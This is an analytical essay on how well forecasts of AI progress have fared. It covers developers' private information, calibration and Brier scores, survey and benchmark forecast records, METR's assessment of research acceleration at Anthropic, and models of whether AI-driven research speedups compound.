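Developers can try models long before anyone else. Pachocki writes that in mid-2023, an internal project called RLSlow gave him confidence that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. OpenAI first released such a reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. For more than a year, outsiders extrapolating from published models were missing a development that OpenAI knew about.

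He makes a similar claim now. He strongly expects, "based on internal results", that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development. Outsiders can't examine those results, so they can't tell whether the results are as good as the ones from 2023 or he is reading too much into them.

Companies also know how their own staff use AI. OpenAI reports that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices. These figures measure effort rather than results, and OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up by as much. Outsiders know them only because OpenAI chose to publish them. In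 2025, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's own projects within 12 to 18 months, a forecast that only Meta could check.

Companies share some of what they know with governments but not with the public. In 2023, Amodei gave the Senate only a coarse summary of Anthropic's findings on biology and offered the details in private briefings.

Private information does not always lead to a good forecast. Amodei could presumably see Anthropic's unreleased models when he made his prediction about code, but his timeline was still too short. A company also sees much less of its competitors' work than of its own.

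### Why they say both

The forecasts and admissions might fit together if developers know the direction of progress but not its speed. Amodei's 2023 testimony shows how this could happen. He measured a system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of each chip and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing 2 to 5 times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying the low figures gives 2 × 1.41 × 2, or about 5.7 times a year, and the high figures give 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times. The time until the total has grown a thousandfold is

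t = ln(1,000) / ln(yearly growth)

which is about 4.0 years at the low rate and 2.3 at the high one. Someone could be certain that the thousandfold increase was coming and still be unsure by 20 months when it would arrive. They would also have to work out what a thousandfold increase would enable a model to do.

The code forecast fits this explanation, since its direction was right and its date was wrong. The explanation works less well for particular skills. Anthropic apparently didn't train Claude Mythos Preview for hacking, and the model's large improvement in that skill became clear only in testing. The explanation also doesn't account for why companies publish such exact dates, unless they treat them as targets.

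Developers might know a lot about their next model and little about the one after that. Amodei suggested something like this when he hoped that early signs of a danger in "model six" would show up in "model five". When a company talks about its next model, it may already have that model running, in which case it is reporting what it has seen. But Pachocki's essay describes nearly the reverse, with surprises in single training runs and a steady rise in intelligence over several years.

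Both statements can be true, because Amodei was talking about particular dangers and Pachocki about general intelligence. The record of forecasts is too short to decide between them. Amodei's forecast of three to six months was wrong. OpenAI says its forecast of eleven months came true, but that forecast was a goal, and the company itself judged whether it had been met.

Both kinds of statement could also serve the companies' interests. Bold forecasts help attract investors and staff. Axios points out that "a few years" is a convenient interval because it is close enough to be exciting and far enough away for people to forget the original promise. Admissions of danger can also help the companies. In September 2026, experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own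 safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

Amodei warned in an essay on 12 September 2026 that agents could be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. In November, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, he published another essay calling for the US government to have the power to pause development. A company that is ahead may find such rules easier to accept than one trying to catch up.

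But some developers have slowed their own work in response to the risks they admit. Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen a step that set it back less. A speaker's interest also explains why they make a statement, but doesn't show that the statement is false. Amodei's interest in selling AI did not help jessicata grade his forecast about code.

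People who have left the companies may have less reason to promote them. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He now runs a small research organisation that warns about AI, so he isn't disinterested either. He says it is unclear when companies will automate AI research, but guesses there is about a 50% chance that they will by the end of 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date.

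## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Company leaders are a small group with a stake in what they forecast. Academic researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have also made many predictions about AI, and the outcomes of some are now known. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose expert panel reports every five years, concluded in 2026 that few people had predicted where AI would be today (Smith, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, 2026). Forecasts that have been checked against outcomes give a better idea of how far off people were, and in which direction.

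### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

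The Brier score also rewards her for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she gives an event an 80% chance, her score is one of these:

- it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across her questions. Someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Exaggerating doesn't help. If she believes the chance is q and states p, she should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Scores on different questions aren't directly comparable, since some questions are harder. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger therefore adjust for difficulty when they compare AI models with human forecasters in *How well can large language models predict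 the future?*

For quantities, people often give an interval instead. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The readers' intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer lies inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers will be wrong, compared with about a tenth if they were well calibrated. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on all the questions, both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought it was a fad.

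### The record up to 2022

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their forecasts after ChatGPT appeared and found them "just right" as a whole. But milestones reached earlier than expected can offset those reached later. AI could already write school essays, for example, but still couldn't fold laundry or play the computer game Angry Birds well.

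Forecasts of benchmark scores did worse. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, about the score they had expected in 2025. Steinhardt had found even their 2025 forecast surprisingly fast. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. However, models got better at resisting deliberately altered images more slowly than the forecasters had expected.

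When AI Impacts repeated its survey in mid-2022, researchers thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time of its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One of these 38 was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests, had given it 2.3%.

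### One year ahead

The best-documented recent test of AI forecasts is a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, predicting the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. Some of the starting values below are ranges because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open.

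| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 to 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% to 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
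| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were good, though one result was well above the median forecast and one was somewhat below it. But the respondents were unusual. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people to exist by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Respondents who expected such machines later forecast the next year's benchmark results about as well as those who expected them sooner.

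The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cyber attacks, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from always giving 50%. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new kind of weapon, but OpenAI's definition also covered giving useful help to people with basic training.

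### The expert panel, and Todd's comparison

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of scientists, economists, industry staff and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what company leaders were warning about. They also found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

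Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

His own forecasts also mostly underestimated the speed of progress. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. By his account, the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI gives 40.7%) and 94% by September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI published a corrected version of the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Even so, he hadn't expected the score to reach 97% until 2030.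 The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025 at least seven months before he made his forecast, so the information needed for a better one was available.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average for every group. He reports that the score reached 53% a year early, though I know of no independent confirmation of that figure. Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, while Todd predicted six. He says it reached three hours in April.

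Todd chose which forecasts to compare and graded his own forecasts, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the general direction of the errors. But the Olympiad result also supports his view that superforecasters did worse than experts at predicting AI progress.

Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. Metaculus, a site where anyone can post predictions, asked *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The question drew 293 forecasters. The answer was no, but it would have been yes if the deadline had been a year later.

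People can also misread a panel's forecasts. One question described possible states of AI in 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually say that a "rapid" scenario was the closest match. The average answer was 23%. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability that the scenario would happen, then corrected its wording after readers objected.

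### Researchers' dates and the mathematics surprise

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and that about 10% responded. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

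Researchers were surveyed on when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 2024 answer was 2098, which is 56 years later. The two answers seem inconsistent, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys are subject to such framing effects and may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But staff at the leading AI companies are probably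 underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on.

According to Todd, the same researchers didn't expect AI to solve a major open mathematical problem until about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Oddly, this is 12 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them has solved.

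In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have yet to validate the proof, and Todd expects this could take several years. The Clay Institute awards the prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and has gained general acceptance. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Many came with proofs that a computer can check in the language Lean. OpenAI warned that the others, which people have yet to check, could contain errors.

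In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Anthropic had shortened the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because Lean can check every step, such a proof is much stronger evidence than one that nobody has checked. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't exploit a fault in Lean.

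If any of these proofs of a Millennium problem holds up, the researchers' median date was nearly three decades too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, so his Brier score would be 0.86. The panel's forecast would look better, because its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040, which is compatible with a solution in 2026.

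### Dates that moved in both directions

Surprise at the speed of AI progress is only part of the record. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The authors chose the year they thought likeliest, but a distribution with a long tail of later dates has a median after its likeliest year. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the outset that his median was already 2028 and that some of his co-authors' medians were later still.

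The project has since changed its dates and the milestones it forecasts. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is, roughly, AI so good that the company would rather fire all its human researchers than work with the best people without AI.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
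|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over AI research | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably in 2027 |

The later dates in 2025 matched events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories of prediction, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, with more data, they put the figure at about 75%. Todd's figure of 70% to 90% fits the July estimate but not the original 65%.

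In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that new models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raises a year's growth from about 4.5-fold to 8-fold. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his new doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date about six months closer.

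Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. These estimates shortened its timelines only slightly.

The change in November was much larger. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November, and they concluded that the model was wrong. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential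 RSI in 2027* that METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. But METR's range for the overall increase was 1.3 to 3 times, and a true value near the bottom would be much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their predicted date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Not all forecasts moved earlier in 2026. The Metaculus community's median date for the first general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The date may have failed to move earlier partly because the question requires robotics. The system must assemble a model car as well as pass written tests, so faster progress in mathematics and programming doesn't necessarily bring the date closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition that doesn't require robotics, under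 which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected this in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it happens before 2100.

### Why forecasts of capability were too slow

Todd blames two mistakes for his errors. One was that he often forecast halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the speedup would last. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued. Kokotajlo and colleagues also had to shorten their doubling time, so Todd wasn't the only careful forecaster to give the older trend too much weight.

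His second mistake was to misjudge what steady progress looks like on a percentage scale. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. This is easier to see with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Doubling the odds takes a score from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, and from 90% to 95%. A forecaster who extends a straight line from low scores will therefore underestimate how fast scores rise in the middle of the range.

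A forecast based on odds still depends on where the trend begins, and a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have defended either of two starting points. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 34. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached about 91% by the end of September 2026, close to the 94% that Todd reports. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% with o3 in December 2024. Starting from there, the odds only roughly doubled during 2025, and the same method gives about 55%.

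The choice of questions may also have made forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do in general. Benchmark designers and survey writers want questions whose answers will change soon, so they tend to pick tasks that models are just beginning to manage. Forecasters who expect the usual rate of progress will predict too little on these tasks, even if they are right about AI tasks in general. The 2016 milestones fit this explanation, because they included physical tasks that are still unsolved and the forecasts were about right overall. But forecasters can see which questions they have been asked, so they could allow for this. The explanation also doesn't account for why people underestimated revenue, which was an obvious thing to ask about in any year.

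Mistakes on different benchmarks aren't independent. A model that improves at programming usually improves at mathematics too, so one underestimate of general progress can produce five wrong forecasts. Todd's comparison also covers only 18 months, in which the same fast trend continued, so its questions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. I think the best explanation for the slow forecasts of 2025 is that forecasters relied on the older trend, but today's forecasts won't necessarily be too slow as well. Forecasters who now expect the faster trend could predict too much progress if it ends.

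### Capability and its effects on the economy

Forecasters have often overestimated AI's effects on jobs and growth. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. AI had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility.

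Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found a similar contrast in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with prize money. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated most other signs of progress, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. In the AI Digest's survey, some of the people who expected a surge of public concern thought job losses would cause it, but the surge didn't come.

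Demand for AI is a large exception. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. News reports from August are consistent with this, with Reuters putting Anthropic above $65 billion and The Business Times putting OpenAI above $40 billion. Even *AI 2027* forecast too little, at $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026. Use at work also grew faster than forecast. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

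Revenue can far exceed forecasts without much effect on the whole economy. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so even if all of the $100 billion in revenue came from American customers, it would be about 0.3% of output. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. The forecasts that predicted changes too early were mostly about particular jobs.

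Some of the gap comes from what benchmarks leave out. Naam cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google which suggest that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on programming tasks with results that are easy to check, the 50% time horizon seems to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same model's time horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the work, and someone who correctly forecasts METR's figure could be badly wrong about both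 kinds of task.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gaps like these to persist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must reorganise their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the factory. On this view, fast progress on benchmarks is not evidence of fast change elsewhere.

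A joint article published in November 2025 set out where *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree. Both sides expected the best models to score close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks soon. They also agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became much more general, and that a very strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not. Both views therefore fit the high scores and little effect on growth seen so far. They disagree about whether AI will soon be able to do the rebuilding itself, and few of the forecasting questions scored so far were designed to test that.

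## Why forecasts lose precision over two to three years

The AI Digest's respondents forecast one year of benchmark progress quite well. Over two or three years, people who agree about how good today's models are can still make very different forecasts, because they disagree about how fast models improve and what could change that pace.

### How a small difference in pace grows

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 12 hours. A month earlier, METR had published three doubling times for this measure, all calculated from the same series of models and differing only in the starting year. The time horizon doubled every 89 days counting from 2024, every 131 days from 2023, and every 196 days from 2019.

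If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Starting from 12 hours, this gives:

| Time after February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 hours | 32 hours | 23 hours | 2 |
| 12 months | 206 hours | 83 hours | 44 hours | 5 |
| 24 months | 3,550 hours | 570 hours | 160 hours | 22 |
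| 30 months | 14,700 hours | 1,500 hours | 300 hours | 48 |

At 40 hours a week, 300 hours is less than two months of work and 14,700 hours is about seven years. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. Nobody has measured a time horizon of thousands of hours, and the doubling time may not stay constant.

With doubling times T₁ and T₂, where T₁ is the shorter, the faster forecast divided by the slower one is

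2^(t × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

If two forecasts start from the same value but assume doubling times of 89 and 196 days, the ratio between them doubles about every 163 days. An error in the starting value instead multiplies every later value by the same amount. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the top is about 13 times the bottom. The two forecasts take about 20 months to differ by that much, and until then uncertainty about the model's starting ability is the larger source of error.

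More data has only partly settled the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. This casts doubt on the 196-day figure, but Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

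### What METR found at Anthropic

The table also depends on the pace staying the same after February 2026. The pace might change if developers use each model to build the next one faster. The most detailed outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal surveys, figures on training compute and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 key employees.

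Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate applies to well-specified tasks and uses the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Zvi points out that someone who plots only the public models can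 still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

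Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster too. He also thinks it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published the 1.9 figure and the index behind it, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

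### One company or the whole industry

Anthropic's models can start improving faster without the industry's best models doing so. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024. That change came from OpenAI's introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor. Each company sped up once, so the industry's best models are not improving at four times the original pace.

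Anthropic may therefore have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI and gained the same benefit from it. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 speedup, because agents were not good enough then. METR also lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. Naam makes a similar point and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. The analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

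Anthropic's pace should now level off if it was catching up, but should rise again with better models if its models are speeding up its work. The published scores are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also matched the data quite well. Multiplying the industry's recent pace by 1.9 is not a reliable way to predict the best model from any company in 2028.

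### From a doubling to a tenfold speedup

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the assessment's finding that progress has doubled and infers in three steps how much faster researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her first step treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements, such as a training method that gets the same result with half the compute. Growth rates of a product add up. If compute contributes growth c and algorithms contribute s, the total is c + s. To double the total while c stays the same, algorithms must contribute 2(c + s) − c, which is 2s + c. Relative to the old rate, that is

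(2s + c) / s = 2 + c/s

Algorithmic progress must have tripled if compute had contributed as much as algorithms, or increased 2.5-fold if compute had contributed half as much. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

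algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If there is no more compute for experiments than there would have been anyway, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour (2² to 3²).

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra thinks that after several months, keeping up the higher pace may require a labour speedup of about tenfold. She compares this to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one.

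Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Her second step would give a speedup of 2.7 to 4.8 if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 10 to 39 if it were 0.3. She notes that her tenfold figure is surprisingly close to Anthropic employees' estimates, but METR gave those estimates little weight.

She thinks the acceleration could compound, because faster researchers would build better models, which would speed the researchers up further. A simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But under her formula, each further gain would take much more labour. Doubling the original pace takes about 6 to 9 times the original labour. Quadrupling it would require algorithmic progress at 5.5 to 7 times the old rate, which takes 30 to 49 times the original labour. The total labour would therefore have to grow about fivefold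 between the first doubling and the second, and by more if ideas get harder to find.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Suppose each doubling of models' capability makes research m times as fast, and each doubling requires d times as much research as the one before. Then each doubling takes d/m times as long as the one before. If m is larger than d, each doubling takes less time than the last. If d is larger, each takes more time, even though AI is still speeding up research.

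Small differences in this ratio have large effects. The figures below start from 12 hours, with a first doubling of 131 days:

| Each doubling takes | After 12 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 103 hours | 31,000 hours |
| The same time | 83 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 10% more time than the last | 72 hours | 560 hours |

After a year, the three cases would be almost impossible to tell apart with a measurement as rough as the one for Opus 4.6. After 30 months, the highest is 55 times the lowest. The growth in the first row can't continue indefinitely, because under its formula infinitely many doublings would occur within 1,310 days. Forecasters disagree about how far it would go before something stopped it.

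In November 2026, Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They agreed on more than he had expected. Erdil said the main difference between them was how likely they thought a "software-only singularity" was. In this scenario, the amount of compute stays fixed, but better AIs use it so much more efficiently that each improvement speeds up the next, through many tenfold gains. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak for a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

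Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research in 2027 or soon after, and thinks progress will then most likely accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although that may refer to all kinds of work rather than AI research alone. Both men know about the same models and METR report, so their forecasts differ mostly because of their views on feedback.

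Evidence from inside OpenAI gives some support to Erdil's caution. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Progress was fast, but success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Because a research project needs all of its parts, the work that agents do badly may hold up the rest.

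OpenAI also surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is about as productive as the full team without them, agents make each remaining person as productive as about 1.7 people, far below the twelvefold figure from Anthropic. The questions and companies differ, and some respondents may have named less than they would have given up. Still, a team whose members worked ten times as fast with agents would presumably give up more than 40% of its headcount to keep them.

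Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests imply lengths 33 and 41 times as long. If the 33-fold gap stayed fixed, real work would trail the tests by only about 22 months, because the gap is about five doublings and each takes 131 days. But if the gap is growing, as Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest, the delay grows too.

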